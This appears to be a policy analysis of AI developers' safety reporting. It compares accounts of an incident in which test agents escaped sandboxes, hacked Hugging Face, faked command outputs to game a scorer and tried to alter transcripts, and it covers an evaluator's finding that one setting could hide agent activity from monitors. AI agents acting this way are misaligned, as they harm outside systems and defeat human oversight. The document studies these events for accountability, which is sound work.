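In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face's systems. On August 26, OpenAI published a report on the incident, and the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research published their own. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) compares the two. The table also draws on summaries that OpenAI and Redwood published.

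| Question | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|
| What period did they examine? | From the first warning signs in May to the days after the attack | Mostly July 7 to 13 |
| Which models were responsible? | Mainly an internal research model, with some activity by GPT-5.6 Sol | The same, with Sol responsible for roughly 5% |
| Why did the agents attack Hugging Face? | Looking for solutions was a primary driver, and many also wanted to satisfy the automatic scorer | Mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it |
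| Did OpenAI's safeguards and monitoring work? | No, it missed early signs | Outside the agreed scope |

The two accounts agree on most of what they both cover, but they emphasize different motives. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) first describes agents that cheated by looking up solutions. It later explains that many had found the required answer days before and kept attacking because they thought the scorer would reject it. METR and Redwood put that second motive first. A reader who stopped at OpenAI's first explanation would see the attack as an unusually aggressive search for answers and miss how much of it was an attempt to disguise cheating.

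*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and 700 joined the attack. In more than 7% of the transcripts, agents had deliberately falsified the displayed result of a command, though the cases the investigators saw were easy to spot. The agents were usually trying to deceive the automatic scorer and seldom seemed to want to deceive people.

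According to OpenAI's records, its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI concluded that a major cause of the incident was that agents faced apparently impossible tasks and rarely gave up.

The agreement between the reports would be stronger evidence if the investigators had gathered their information separately. METR and Redwood worked from about 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI gave them, and OpenAI used some of their findings in its own report. A second reading of the same transcripts can correct a biased interpretation, but it can't supply missing records. The agents had also tried to alter the transcripts, though the investigators saw no sign that the attempts had succeeded.

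METR and Redwood took no payment for the investigation. According to the text reposted in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three people spent a total of six days at OpenAI, and the company removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking it was outside their agreed scope.

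Nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed its account of how it detected the attack. Much of that account is unfavourable to OpenAI, which makes it easier to believe. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI acknowledges that in late May one of its teams saw agents using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access, and that the leaders who handled a related security problem in July didn't understand its significance.

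OpenAI had less choice about its most important admission, that its models were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had disclosed the attack and reported it to law enforcement five days before OpenAI's announcement. If investigators had traced the attack to OpenAI first, its silence would have looked much worse. OpenAI could more easily have left out what one team noticed in May.

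The more favourable claims deserve less trust. OpenAI stated, based on its own later tests, that the safeguards it used for released models at the time would have prevented the attack. METR and Redwood did not assess safeguards, so their work neither supports nor contradicts this claim. Forlini also found that OpenAI had not published the prompt it gave the agents. METR had observed in its report on Sol that the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so without the prompt, readers can't tell how much of the agents' behaviour came from the models rather than their instructions.

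Hugging Face published its own account on July 29, with evidence from its systems. OpenAI does not control that evidence, just as nursing homes do not control the hospital claims that record their residents' falls. Readers can use it to check what the agents did at Hugging Face, but not what OpenAI's staff had noticed in the weeks before.

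## Legal duties to publish AI safety reports

California, New York and the European Union now require AI developers to report on the risks of their most powerful models. Requiring a report doesn't by itself make it informative, since careful and careless developers both have to file. A law can help if it penalizes false statements, or if it requires developers to answer questions that a careless developer can't answer well without lying.

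The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and its amended text, in the New York Legislature's *A. 9449*, copies much of SB 53 word for word. In the EU, the AI Act imposes the duties, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains in detail how a company can meet them. Following the Code is optional, and according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies may show that they comply with the Act in other ways.

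### Who has to report

SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply to "frontier developers", which have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, those whose revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A young company with a very powerful model but little revenue would therefore be exempt from most of them. The EU's Code has no revenue test, though it lets smaller companies give less detail. The European Commission describes the Code's safety chapter as relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models.

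| | California | New York | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public safety framework | Full text, reviewed every year | Full text, reviewed every year | A summary, where necessary to assess or reduce risk |
| Public report on a new model | By the release date | By the release date | A summary, where necessary to assess or reduce risk |
| Confidential reports | Summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | Summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | The full framework, and a full report on each model, normally updated every six months for the most capable |
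| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### What the public can read

Under SB 53, a smaller frontier developer has to publish only basic facts about a new model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved. The last requirement removes an ambiguity, because a developer that used none has to say so instead of omitting the subject.

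SB 53 doesn't specify how long or detailed these summaries must be, and a developer may put them in its system card. A developer could probably meet much of the requirement by writing in a few sentences that it tested the model and found the risk low. New York's wording on frameworks is slightly stricter because it requires a company to describe "in detail" how it handles each subject, while California's requires a description of how the company "approaches" each one. New York's regulator can also write rules that require further reports, so the state's requirements could become more demanding without a new law.

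Both states allow companies to redact trade secrets and information that could endanger security. A company that does so must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, so readers can at least see that something is missing. It must also keep the unredacted version for five years.

### What only regulators can read

Large developers must also summarise the catastrophic risks of using their models internally, such as a model evading oversight. They send these summaries to the Office of Emergency Services in California and to a new office in the Department of Financial Services in New York. Neither state will release them under its public records law.

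Confidentiality may make companies more candid, as in the earlier example of a near miss that a company would admit to an inspector but not to its customers. But outside researchers, competitors and most employees never see the summary, so they can't point out any errors in it.

The EU's regulator, the AI Office, should receive far more. Under the Code's rules on model reports, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, a company must explain why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what would make that explanation invalid. It must include all evaluation results relevant to those risks, and explain how it scored the tests and drew out the model's abilities. It must also define measurable risk levels, including at least one the model hasn't reached. This addresses the problem of a "low" rating that no stated result would have changed, although the Code still allows qualitative estimates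 of risk. Finally, the company must estimate when one of its models will exceed the highest risk level any of them has reached so far, and the AI Office can later check that estimate against what happened.

Companies must also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Suppose a model failed 20% of a test's tasks only because its tools crashed, so its score understates its abilities. Five random samples would include at least one of these failures 67% of the time. If crashes affected only 2% of tasks, the chance would fall to 10% with five samples, but would be 87% with 100. The AI Office can ask for more samples, but the company selects the samples itself, so the AI Office has to trust that they are random.

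The Code also requires a company to assess its framework at least once a year and record every time it didn't follow the framework, and why. Such a record would contain admissions of violations, which are the most credible kind of statement. But the Code's rule on notifying the AI Office covers frameworks and their updates and doesn't mention these assessments, so the Office may see an admission only if it asks.

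### Which incidents count

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A "critical safety incident" must meet one of four conditions:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
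- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

According to a California State Assembly analysis, lawmakers narrowed some of these categories to incidents that actually cause harm. An attack like the one on Hugging Face, if it injured nobody and did limited damage, would qualify only under the fourth condition, and lawyers could dispute whether it did. The Code is broader and requires a company to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model within five days.

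Anthropic accidentally removed the biological filters from contractors' conversations, but this doesn't seem to meet any of California's four conditions unless somebody used the answers to cause harm. Companies can therefore choose whether to admit many of the lapses from which readers would learn the most about their safeguards.

### Which statements must be true

SB 53 and the RAISE Act ban frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. The laws also ban large developers from misleading anyone about whether they follow their own frameworks. These bans cover blog posts and interviews as well as required reports. Because they include misleading statements, a developer that published its one favourable test and hid three failures could break the law even if everything it published was true.

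The ban exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. This protects honest mistakes, which is sensible when nobody knows exactly how to measure these risks, but it also makes a false risk rating hard to prove. A developer that rates a risk "low" when most of its staff privately thought "moderate" can argue that experts reasonably disagree. The exemption is unlikely to help a developer that claims it ran a test when its records show that it didn't.

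Smaller frontier developers also may not make false statements about catastrophic risk, but the civil penalties in both laws apply only to large developers.

Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a company that gives incorrect or misleading information in response to a formal request, but none of the Code's ten commitments is a general ban on false statements.

### Fines compared with the gains from a false report

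Lawmakers cut the proposed penalties sharply. The original maximum for California's SB 53 was $10 million (California Assembly analysis). New York's original maximums were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, ten times the present amounts (the law firm Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act amendment in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

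The smallest company that counts as a large developer takes in $1 million of revenue in about 18 hours. Suppose a bigger developer has annual revenue of $20 billion, and an honest report would delay a new model by three months. If the model would bring in an extra $2 billion a year, the delay would cost $500 million. The table applies the inequality for honest reporting to this bigger developer, counting only the fine and treating a euro as a dollar.

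| Fine | Share of yearly revenue | Largest gain it outweighs at a 10% chance of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| California, one violation: $1 million | 0.005% | $0.1 million |
| New York, later violation: $3 million | 0.015% | $0.3 million |
| California's original proposal: $10 million | 0.05% | $1 million |
| EU maximum: $600 million | 3% | $60 million |

No single fine from either state could deter this lie, even if exposure were certain. The EU's maximum fine could, but only if the chance of exposure were above 83%. California could fine a company for several violations, but it would take 500 maximum fines to cancel the gain, and SB 53 doesn't specify how to count violations. These calculations use maximum fines, and the actual fine depends on how serious the violation is.

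So if the American laws deter large lies, they will do so mostly because exposure can have consequences such as lost customers, investor lawsuits and stricter regulation. Fines could still deter smaller failures, such as publishing a required report late or not at all, because a company has little to gain from them and a $1 million fine may be more than it would save.

### Who can sue and who can speak

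Only California's Attorney General can sue for civil penalties under SB 53. The RAISE Act also leaves its penalties to New York's Attorney General and gives private citizens no right to sue over violations. A researcher who proved that a system card was false could publish the evidence but couldn't sue the developer under either law.

SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers. A developer may not punish an employee who has reasonable cause to believe that it has broken the law or created a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, and who tells the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain colleagues. If the developer retaliates, the employee can sue. Once the employee shows that speaking up contributed to the punishment, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same if the employee had said nothing.

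These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They are the most likely to know whether a risk report is accurate, though an engineer elsewhere in the company might discover a false claim first. Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place. Large developers must also let safety staff report concerns anonymously inside the company, send them monthly updates, and share their reports with directors every quarter.

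The amended RAISE Act has no whistleblower section. The Code lists non-retaliation as one sign of a healthy approach to risk, and a separate EU directive protects whistleblowers.

Because the fines are so small, whistleblowers matter mainly when exposure causes other losses. In the $500 million example, suppose exposure would also cost the company $2 billion in lost customers and lawsuits. If whistleblower protection raised the chance of exposure from 10% to 30%, the expected fine would rise by only $0.2 million, but these other expected losses would rise from $200 million to $600 million, making honesty the cheaper choice.

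An employee's report to the Attorney General is confidential, and SB 53 itself doesn't protect employees who talk to journalists. Customers may learn nothing unless the Attorney General sues. SB 53 requires the Attorney General to publish information about these reports every year from 2027, but only in anonymous, combined form.

It is too early to judge any of these laws by their enforcement. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, the Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026, and the RAISE Act hasn't yet taken effect. California's yearly summaries of critical safety incidents are due from January 2027 and New York's from January 2028. Neither state's summaries will name the companies involved, so they will help readers judge the industry but not a particular developer.

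### Rewriting the promises

Under both American laws, a large developer can also be fined for breaking its own safety framework. But the developer writes the framework, and can weaken an inconvenient commitment instead of breaking it. If the change is material, the developer must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The Code requires a changelog that describes how and why the framework changed.

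Zhu (2026, *Silent Revision*) measured how much readers could learn from developers' own accounts of changes to their public frameworks. Zhu collected the frameworks of 12 developers and traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions, which came from the seven developers with at least two labelled versions. A change counted as material if it altered, for example, a commitment's scope, threshold or strength. Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the developer's announcement or changelog would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction.

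Developers had published an account of eight of the 12 revisions, which contained 392 material changes. They fully identified 140 of these changes and partly identified 134, for example by naming the kind of commitment that had changed without explaining how. They didn't mention the other 118. The share of unreported changes is therefore 64% if partly identified changes count as unreported, and 30% if they don't. xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of any of them.

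Some of the omissions concerned important commitments. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold partly by whether a model could substantially accelerate AI research, "e.g. 2x", compared with 2020–2024. It replaced this with acceleration from "historical rates" and described the capability levels as "sharpened" in its announcement. OpenAI had promised to continue enabling outside research and government access. It kept only an optional clause on outside evaluation in the next version, and left the change out of its 12-item changelog.

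The 64% figure depends on how finely Zhu divided the text. If one sentence in an announcement covers three commitments, counting them separately makes the announcement look less complete. When Zhu counted whole sections instead, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. No announcement could list every small change and remain a useful summary, so a high rate alone isn't evidence of concealment.

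More suspiciously, by the strict standard developers were silent on 70% of the changes that weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, but on only 52% of those that strengthened one. The gap was in the same direction in seven of the eight revisions. Zhu draws no conclusion about intent but suggests decoupling as an explanation, since an organisation that wants to display its rules will more readily describe what it has added than what it has weakened or removed.

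A developer's failure to fully identify a given change is nevertheless weak evidence that the change weakened a commitment. Among existing commitments that changed in these eight revisions, 78% became weaker. The share was 82% for changes the developer didn't fully identify and 69% for those it did.

Zhu also found that 75% of material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Including the 173 new commitments, and counting each as a strengthening, lowers the share to 48%, so the figures don't establish that frameworks as a whole became weaker. These percentages also give every change equal weight, though one removed threshold could be more or less important than ten new commitments to hold meetings.

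The coding is the study's main limitation. Claude models did the first round and the reliability checks, and no person other than Zhu coded the changes independently. Zhu also wrote the coding rules and settled disagreements. Two other Claude models recoded a sample of 50 commitments and agreed closely on which changes were material. Agreement on whether developers had announced the changes was much lower, below the usual minimum even for tentative conclusions. Most of these disagreements were over whether a change was "announced" or "partly announced", which affects the strict rate more than the lenient one. In the sample, the strict rate was 52% and 55% under the two models' coding and 58% under Zhu's.

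SB 53 doesn't seem to have stopped silent changes. The strict rate of silent changes was 60% in the three revisions before the law took effect and 67% in the five afterwards, though eight revisions are too few to show a trend. A developer can justify a revision in general terms without listing what it changed. Zhu therefore proposes requiring developers to list every material change and its direction. A redline, which is a copy of the text with every edit marked, would also satisfy the requirement. Anthropic already publishes redlines for most revisions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, but not for the largest, in which 58 of 86 material changes were silent under the strict standard.

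Readers can compare two versions if both are available. Zhu found nine cases in which a developer had replaced a file under the same address or version label without giving it a new number. Anthropic had also withdrawn three earlier versions of a separate compliance framework, so readers could see its list of changes but couldn't check it against those versions. Zhu notes that Stelling and colleagues scored 12 developers' safety frameworks against 65 criteria, but a score applies only to the version they read. After a revision, a developer could still benefit from a good score for a promise it no longer makes.

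### How strong is the incentive to mislead?

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers have "only weak incentives to mislead" in their reports. SB 53 requires developers to publish how they assess and reduce the risks of using models internally. Regulators and others can use this written record against a developer if its claims later prove incomplete or false.

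This is plausible for specific public claims, which anyone can compare with later evidence. But the argument leaves out the gain from lying, which was $500 million in the example of the delayed model. Charnock and colleagues concede that outsiders may be unable to confirm a report without access to the internal models, and that a developer could understate those models' risks.

Developers probably have a stronger incentive to leave things out than to lie. Charnock and colleagues expect them to be reluctant to reveal weak safeguards or models that work with little supervision. They also warn that a duty to publish could discourage developers from examining their own practices too closely, much as it could discourage a chemical plant from testing its safety. A commenter on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argues that if the ban on misleading statements means any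 remark about catastrophic risk could lead to a lawsuit, the safest course is to make as few as possible. Required reports limit this effect, but companies can still drop the voluntary detail that makes some system cards useful.

More specific questions would leave less room for omission. SB 53 doesn't specify what the quarterly summaries should contain. Charnock and colleagues suggest four priorities:

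- What worrying behaviour the developer monitors for, and how it plans to respond.
- How the abilities of its internal models differ from those of its public ones.
- What safeguards it applies to its internal models.
- What share of the changes to its training systems a human expert reviews, and how.

The last of these is especially useful because the answer includes a number. A developer that reported 80% when its records showed 30% would find it hard to defend the discrepancy as a reasonable difference of opinion.

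### California's choices

In *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Bateman and colleagues examine how California should implement SB 53. They describe the law as trusting companies to design and disclose their own safety practices while government bodies verify the results. They call on California to improve its ability to evaluate models, make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research.

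California still has to settle which companies SB 53 should cover, how detailed their safety frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. The law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend any changes to its definitions by January 1, 2027, and to consider whether outsiders can verify which companies those definitions cover. If frameworks can remain general, few actions would clearly violate them, so the penalty for violations will have little effect.

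After working on the report, three of its contributors joined organisations with an interest in its conclusions. One writer now works at Anthropic, another works at California's Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser works at OpenAI. These organisations probably hired them partly for their expertise, but readers should still know about the connections when they weigh the report's advice on how much to trust developers.

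SB 53 currently relies more on trusting developers than on verifying what they report. It requires officials to review incident reports and lets the Attorney General sue, but it doesn't itself give any agency the power to test models or inspect developers' evaluation records. The European Commission, by contrast, can request information and access to models.

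## Partial checks and what they do to self-reports

Even a regulator with full access to developers' records couldn't check every claim in every system card. It may not need to, because a company that can't tell which of its claims someone will check has a reason to be careful about all of them.

### Costly state verification

The economist Robert Townsend worked out the basic theory in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979). In his model, a lender finances a project, but only the borrower sees how much it earns. The borrower would like to claim that it earned very little, and the lender can learn the truth only by paying for an audit.

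Suppose the project is equally likely to earn anything from $0 to $100, an audit costs $10, and the lender needs to receive $28 on average after paying for audits. Townsend's solution looks like an ordinary loan:

1. The borrower owes $40. If he pays it, the lender asks no questions.
2. If he says he can't pay, the lender audits him and takes whatever the project earned.
3. A borrower who earned $70 would lose by claiming $30, because the audit would find the $70 and the lender would take all of it. A borrower who really earned $30 has no reason to lie either.

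No borrower lies, even though the lender audits only 40% of them. The lender nets an average of $10 from each borrower it audits, and the other 60% pay $40 each, so its overall average is $28.

All unaudited borrowers pay the same amount. If their payments depended on the earnings they reported, they would all report the figure with the lowest payment, just as every company in Smith's proof about cheap talk would send the message that led to the best treatment. The lender therefore learns only that an unaudited project earned at least $40.

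The lender audits the claim that benefits the borrower. In a safety report, that claim is usually "low risk", so a regulator should concentrate its checks on favourable claims and spend less on checking confessions, as Kaplow and Shavell's regulator does. If nearly every developer claims a low risk, checking them all would be expensive. The regulator can instead check some at random, provided that a developer loses enough when a check exposes a lie.

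In the earlier example of 1,000 developers, raising the expected cost of a false pass from $4 million to $28 million cut the share of poor testers who claim a pass from 90% to 30%. Random checks can raise the expected cost this much. If exposure would cost a developer $140 million, a false pass has an expected cost of about $4 million at a 3% chance of exposure and $28 million if checks raise that chance to 20%. Adequate testers then file 686 of the 776 passes, so a reader who sees an unchecked pass should be 88% confident that the developer tested adequately, up from 72%.

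### The Danish tax experiment

Tax authorities have long used partial checks. In many countries, employers and banks also report what they pay each person, and the authority compares their figures with the person's tax return. *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) studied the effect of these third-party reports and of audits in an experiment with over 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and none of the other half. The next year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen taxpayers in both groups.

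The audits found evasion rates of 0.3% for income that third parties also reported and 37% for income that only the taxpayer reported (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2010 working paper). Third parties reported 95% of all income, so the overall rate was about 1.8%. These evasion rates are minimums, since auditors can't find all hidden income, and income without a third-party record is the easiest to hide.

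A simple calculation explains the gap. Suppose a taxpayer hides income to avoid $1,000 in tax, and the penalty if he is caught is another $1,000 on top of the tax. He comes out ahead on average if the chance of detection is below 50%. Few tax authorities audit close to half of all returns. But if his employer has reported the same income, a computer will find the discrepancy even without an audit.

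The working paper found that some personal characteristics predicted evasion, but these mattered much less than whether a person had income that nobody else reported. Even if business owners are less honest than employees, that probably doesn't explain most of their evasion.

Audits and threatening letters significantly affected self-reported income but had no effect on third-party-reported income. Audited taxpayers reported more income the next year, and people who received letters were more likely to raise the figures on their returns. A letter that said an audit was certain had a stronger effect than one that said the tax authority would audit half the group. The 50% threat also worked, so the authority got more honest returns from people it would never audit.

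Most of a system card resembles self-reported income, but METR can contradict a statement about its own findings. Regulators could make more statements checkable by obtaining matching records from other companies. For instance, a cloud provider knows roughly how much computing power it sold to a developer, which could help confirm whether a model exceeds the threshold in SB 53. Nobody outside the developer has a similar record of how it reached a risk rating, so regulators would have to rely on audits to check the rating.

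### Auditors who pass almost everyone

An audit is also a report, and the auditor may have reasons to make it favourable. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested this in Gujarat, India. Factories there with a high potential for pollution must hire a private auditor, who measures their emissions three times a year and reports to the state's pollution regulator. The factory chooses and pays the auditor.

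Duflo and colleagues had independent engineering colleges repeat a sample of the auditors' measurements, unannounced, at the same places in the factories. For particulate air pollution, 93% of the auditors' readings were within the legal limit, and 73% were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. In the repeat measurements, or back-checks, only 19% were in that range and 59% were above the limit. Auditors seem to have chosen figures low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious.

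Some auditors probably took no measurements. Factories reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind, would have cost an estimated 40,000. Auditors could compete on price by skipping work.

Only 41% of the factories were within the limit for particulates, but the certified auditors passed 93%. Readers could therefore learn almost nothing from a pass, which could raise their belief that a factory was within the limit from 41% to at most 44%. A pass had a likelihood ratio of about 1.1, roughly the same as an unverified pass when 90% of poor testers claim one.

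The rules already contained several safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could disqualify those that filed false reports. An audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row. Lenient auditors were still more likely to get work.

The experiment covered 473 factories over two years. For a random half of them, it changed the auditors' incentives in four ways:

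- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements.
- Engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the rate but not which readings the colleges would choose.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the back-checks earned up to 52,500 rupees, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

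The reforms reduced false passes by about 80%. The figures below cover all pollutants and assume that auditors never failed a reading that was within the limit.

| | Usual audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Share of violations that auditors passed | 65% | 14% |
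| Likelihood ratio of a pass | 1.5 | 7 |

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution at the factories with the reformed audits. These firms had the same staff under both systems but different incentives, so more honest auditors don't explain the improvement.

Factories with reformed audits also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. The reduction came mostly from the dirtiest factories, which faced the regulator's harshest penalties. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. The estimated reduction also depends partly on a few very dirty factories in the comparison group, and it fell to 0.11 standard deviations when Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings.

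The experiment can't separate the effects of the four changes, because every factory in the reformed group got all of them. The changes probably depend on each other. A factory could still bribe a randomly assigned auditor if nobody repeated the measurements, and back-checks alone would leave auditors competing for clients who want leniency. The pollution that auditors reported jumped when accuracy pay began, which is some evidence that the pay had its own effect.

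Back-checks may also have improved audits outside the reformed group. Near the end of the experiment, auditors who had recently been back-checked reported more accurately at factories under the old system, where they had not previously faced back-checks. Duflo and colleagues consider this evidence tentative, but the theory of partial checks predicts this result.

### What a sample reveals

Checking a sample of claims discourages false reports and lets readers estimate how many claims are false. Suppose an auditor picks 20 claims at random from a system card, compares them with the developer's records and finds that 3 are false. The best single estimate is that 15% of the card's claims are false, but a different 20 could have given a different result. The Wilson method, a standard way to calculate the uncertainty of a percentage, gives a 95% interval of about 5% to 36%.

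| False claims in the sample | Best estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 0% | 0% to 16% |
| 3 of 20 | 15% | 5% to 36% |
| 15 of 100 | 15% | 9% to 23% |
| 60 of 400 | 15% | 12% to 19% |

If the card contains 200 claims, finding 3 false ones in a sample of 20 suggests that between about 10 and 72 of the 200 are false. That range is too wide for comparing two developers, but even 10 false claims would be a good reason to distrust the card. Even if all 20 sampled claims are true, up to 16% of the card's claims could still be false.

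A regulator with a limited budget could instead examine a few companies thoroughly. That works for factories, where a sample of several hundred can represent thousands. But Zhu found only 12 AI developers with safety frameworks to study, and they differ widely. After a thorough audit of three, readers would still know little about the other nine.

Checking 20 claims from each of the 12 developers would take 240 checks and produce an estimate for every developer, so none could count on avoiding a check that year. In a card with 200 claims, each false claim would have a 10% chance of being sampled. If ten claims were false, the auditor would have a 66% chance of finding at least one, so developers that lie often would be much more likely to be exposed.

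A simple random sample is as likely to include a model's release date as the strength of its safeguards. The auditor could instead check every claim that the decision to release the model depended on, and sample the rest. The auditor should also pick the sample after publication, since a developer that knew it in advance could take care over only the sampled claims. Someone also has to decide beforehand what counts as false. An auditor can compare "we ran 1,800 scenarios" with a log, but would probably have to classify "the risk is low" as a judgment that no record can confirm.

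### Illinois, California and the White House

Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), large developers must be audited every year starting January 1, 2028, or 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that neither California nor New York requires such audits. New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement in the RAISE Act, but *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that it was dropped after months of negotiations heavily influenced by the industry.

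The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the governor's signature, requires that the auditor have access to all reasonably necessary material, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The auditor then reports whether the developer "substantially complied" with its duties, describes any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

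Those duties include not making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor could therefore compare the claims in a system card with the records behind them, though the bill doesn't specify how many claims to check. A narrower audit might only confirm that the developer has a framework and follows it. A developer with a vague framework could pass that audit easily.

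The bill forbids developers and auditors from having a financial interest in each other, and forbids payment that depends on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays its own auditor.

| | Usual audit in Gujarat | Reformed audit in Gujarat | Illinois bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The factory | The researchers, at random | The developer |
| Who pays? | The factory | A central fund | The developer |
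| Can the fee depend on the result? | In practice, yes | Only on its accuracy | No |
| Who repeats some of the work? | Normally nobody | Independent colleges | The audit rules name nobody |
| Who sees the report? | The factory and the regulator | The factory and the regulator | The public, with redactions |

An auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient even if this year's fee is fixed. Illinois has one advantage over Gujarat in that the auditor must describe its methods and list the staff involved in a report that the developer publishes. Researchers and journalists could notice careless work, which could damage an auditor's good reputation. They could notice far more if someone also repeated a sample of the auditor's checks, but that would require a change to the audit rules or voluntary cooperation from developers.

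California's AB 1405, a 2025 bill, would create a public registry of AI auditors and let people report their misconduct. The registry would help a developer's customers find out who an auditor is and whether anyone has complained. But Gujarat certified its auditors and could disqualify them, and they still passed most of the factories that broke the rules. A registry would be more useful if it published how often second checks confirmed each auditor's findings.

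On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a voluntary agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord isn't legally enforceable, so a company that hired a lenient auditor, or none, would mainly risk its reputation.

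### Evaluators inside the companies

An auditor who visits once a year sees what the company has prepared. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let independent evaluators into their companies with access similar to that of employees. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) examines how such arrangements could work. It reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic promised ongoing access, with desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of the company's own risk assessors. A pledge is easy to make, but outsiders will be able to tell whether evaluators have arrived and published anything.

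METR already tried the approach on a small scale in March 2026, when it sent one staff member to Anthropic for three weeks to attack part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. The evaluator found that changing a single setting could relabel an agent's activity so that the monitors ignored it. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR considered this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure. Another bug had left some agents' activity unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it within a day. An outside evaluator with access only to the model probably wouldn't have found either problem.

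METR's public account of the exercise leaves out what happens after a monitor raises an alarm. This matters because even a monitor that catches everything is of little use if nobody reads its warnings in time.

METR and Redwood Research carried out the second such assessment, on the Hugging Face incident. They planned two days at OpenAI but needed six, partly to obtain a more complete set of transcripts. They couldn't query the model responsible or inspect the relevant infrastructure data directly. The message board had 1.2 million entries, too many to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. That analysis alone used about $400,000 of computing.

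Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators get the same access as employees doing similar work, and that developers explain why whenever they refuse a request. The refusals are informative. If an evaluator picks 20 claims at random and the developer withholds the records for 4 of them, readers know those 4 remain unverified.

Evaluators' independence depends on their financial ties and on where they can work next. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators should have no significant commercial ties to the developer and that their pay shouldn't depend on their findings. They also suggest a waiting period before evaluators can work for a developer they have assessed. Some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before they can work for a bank they supervised.

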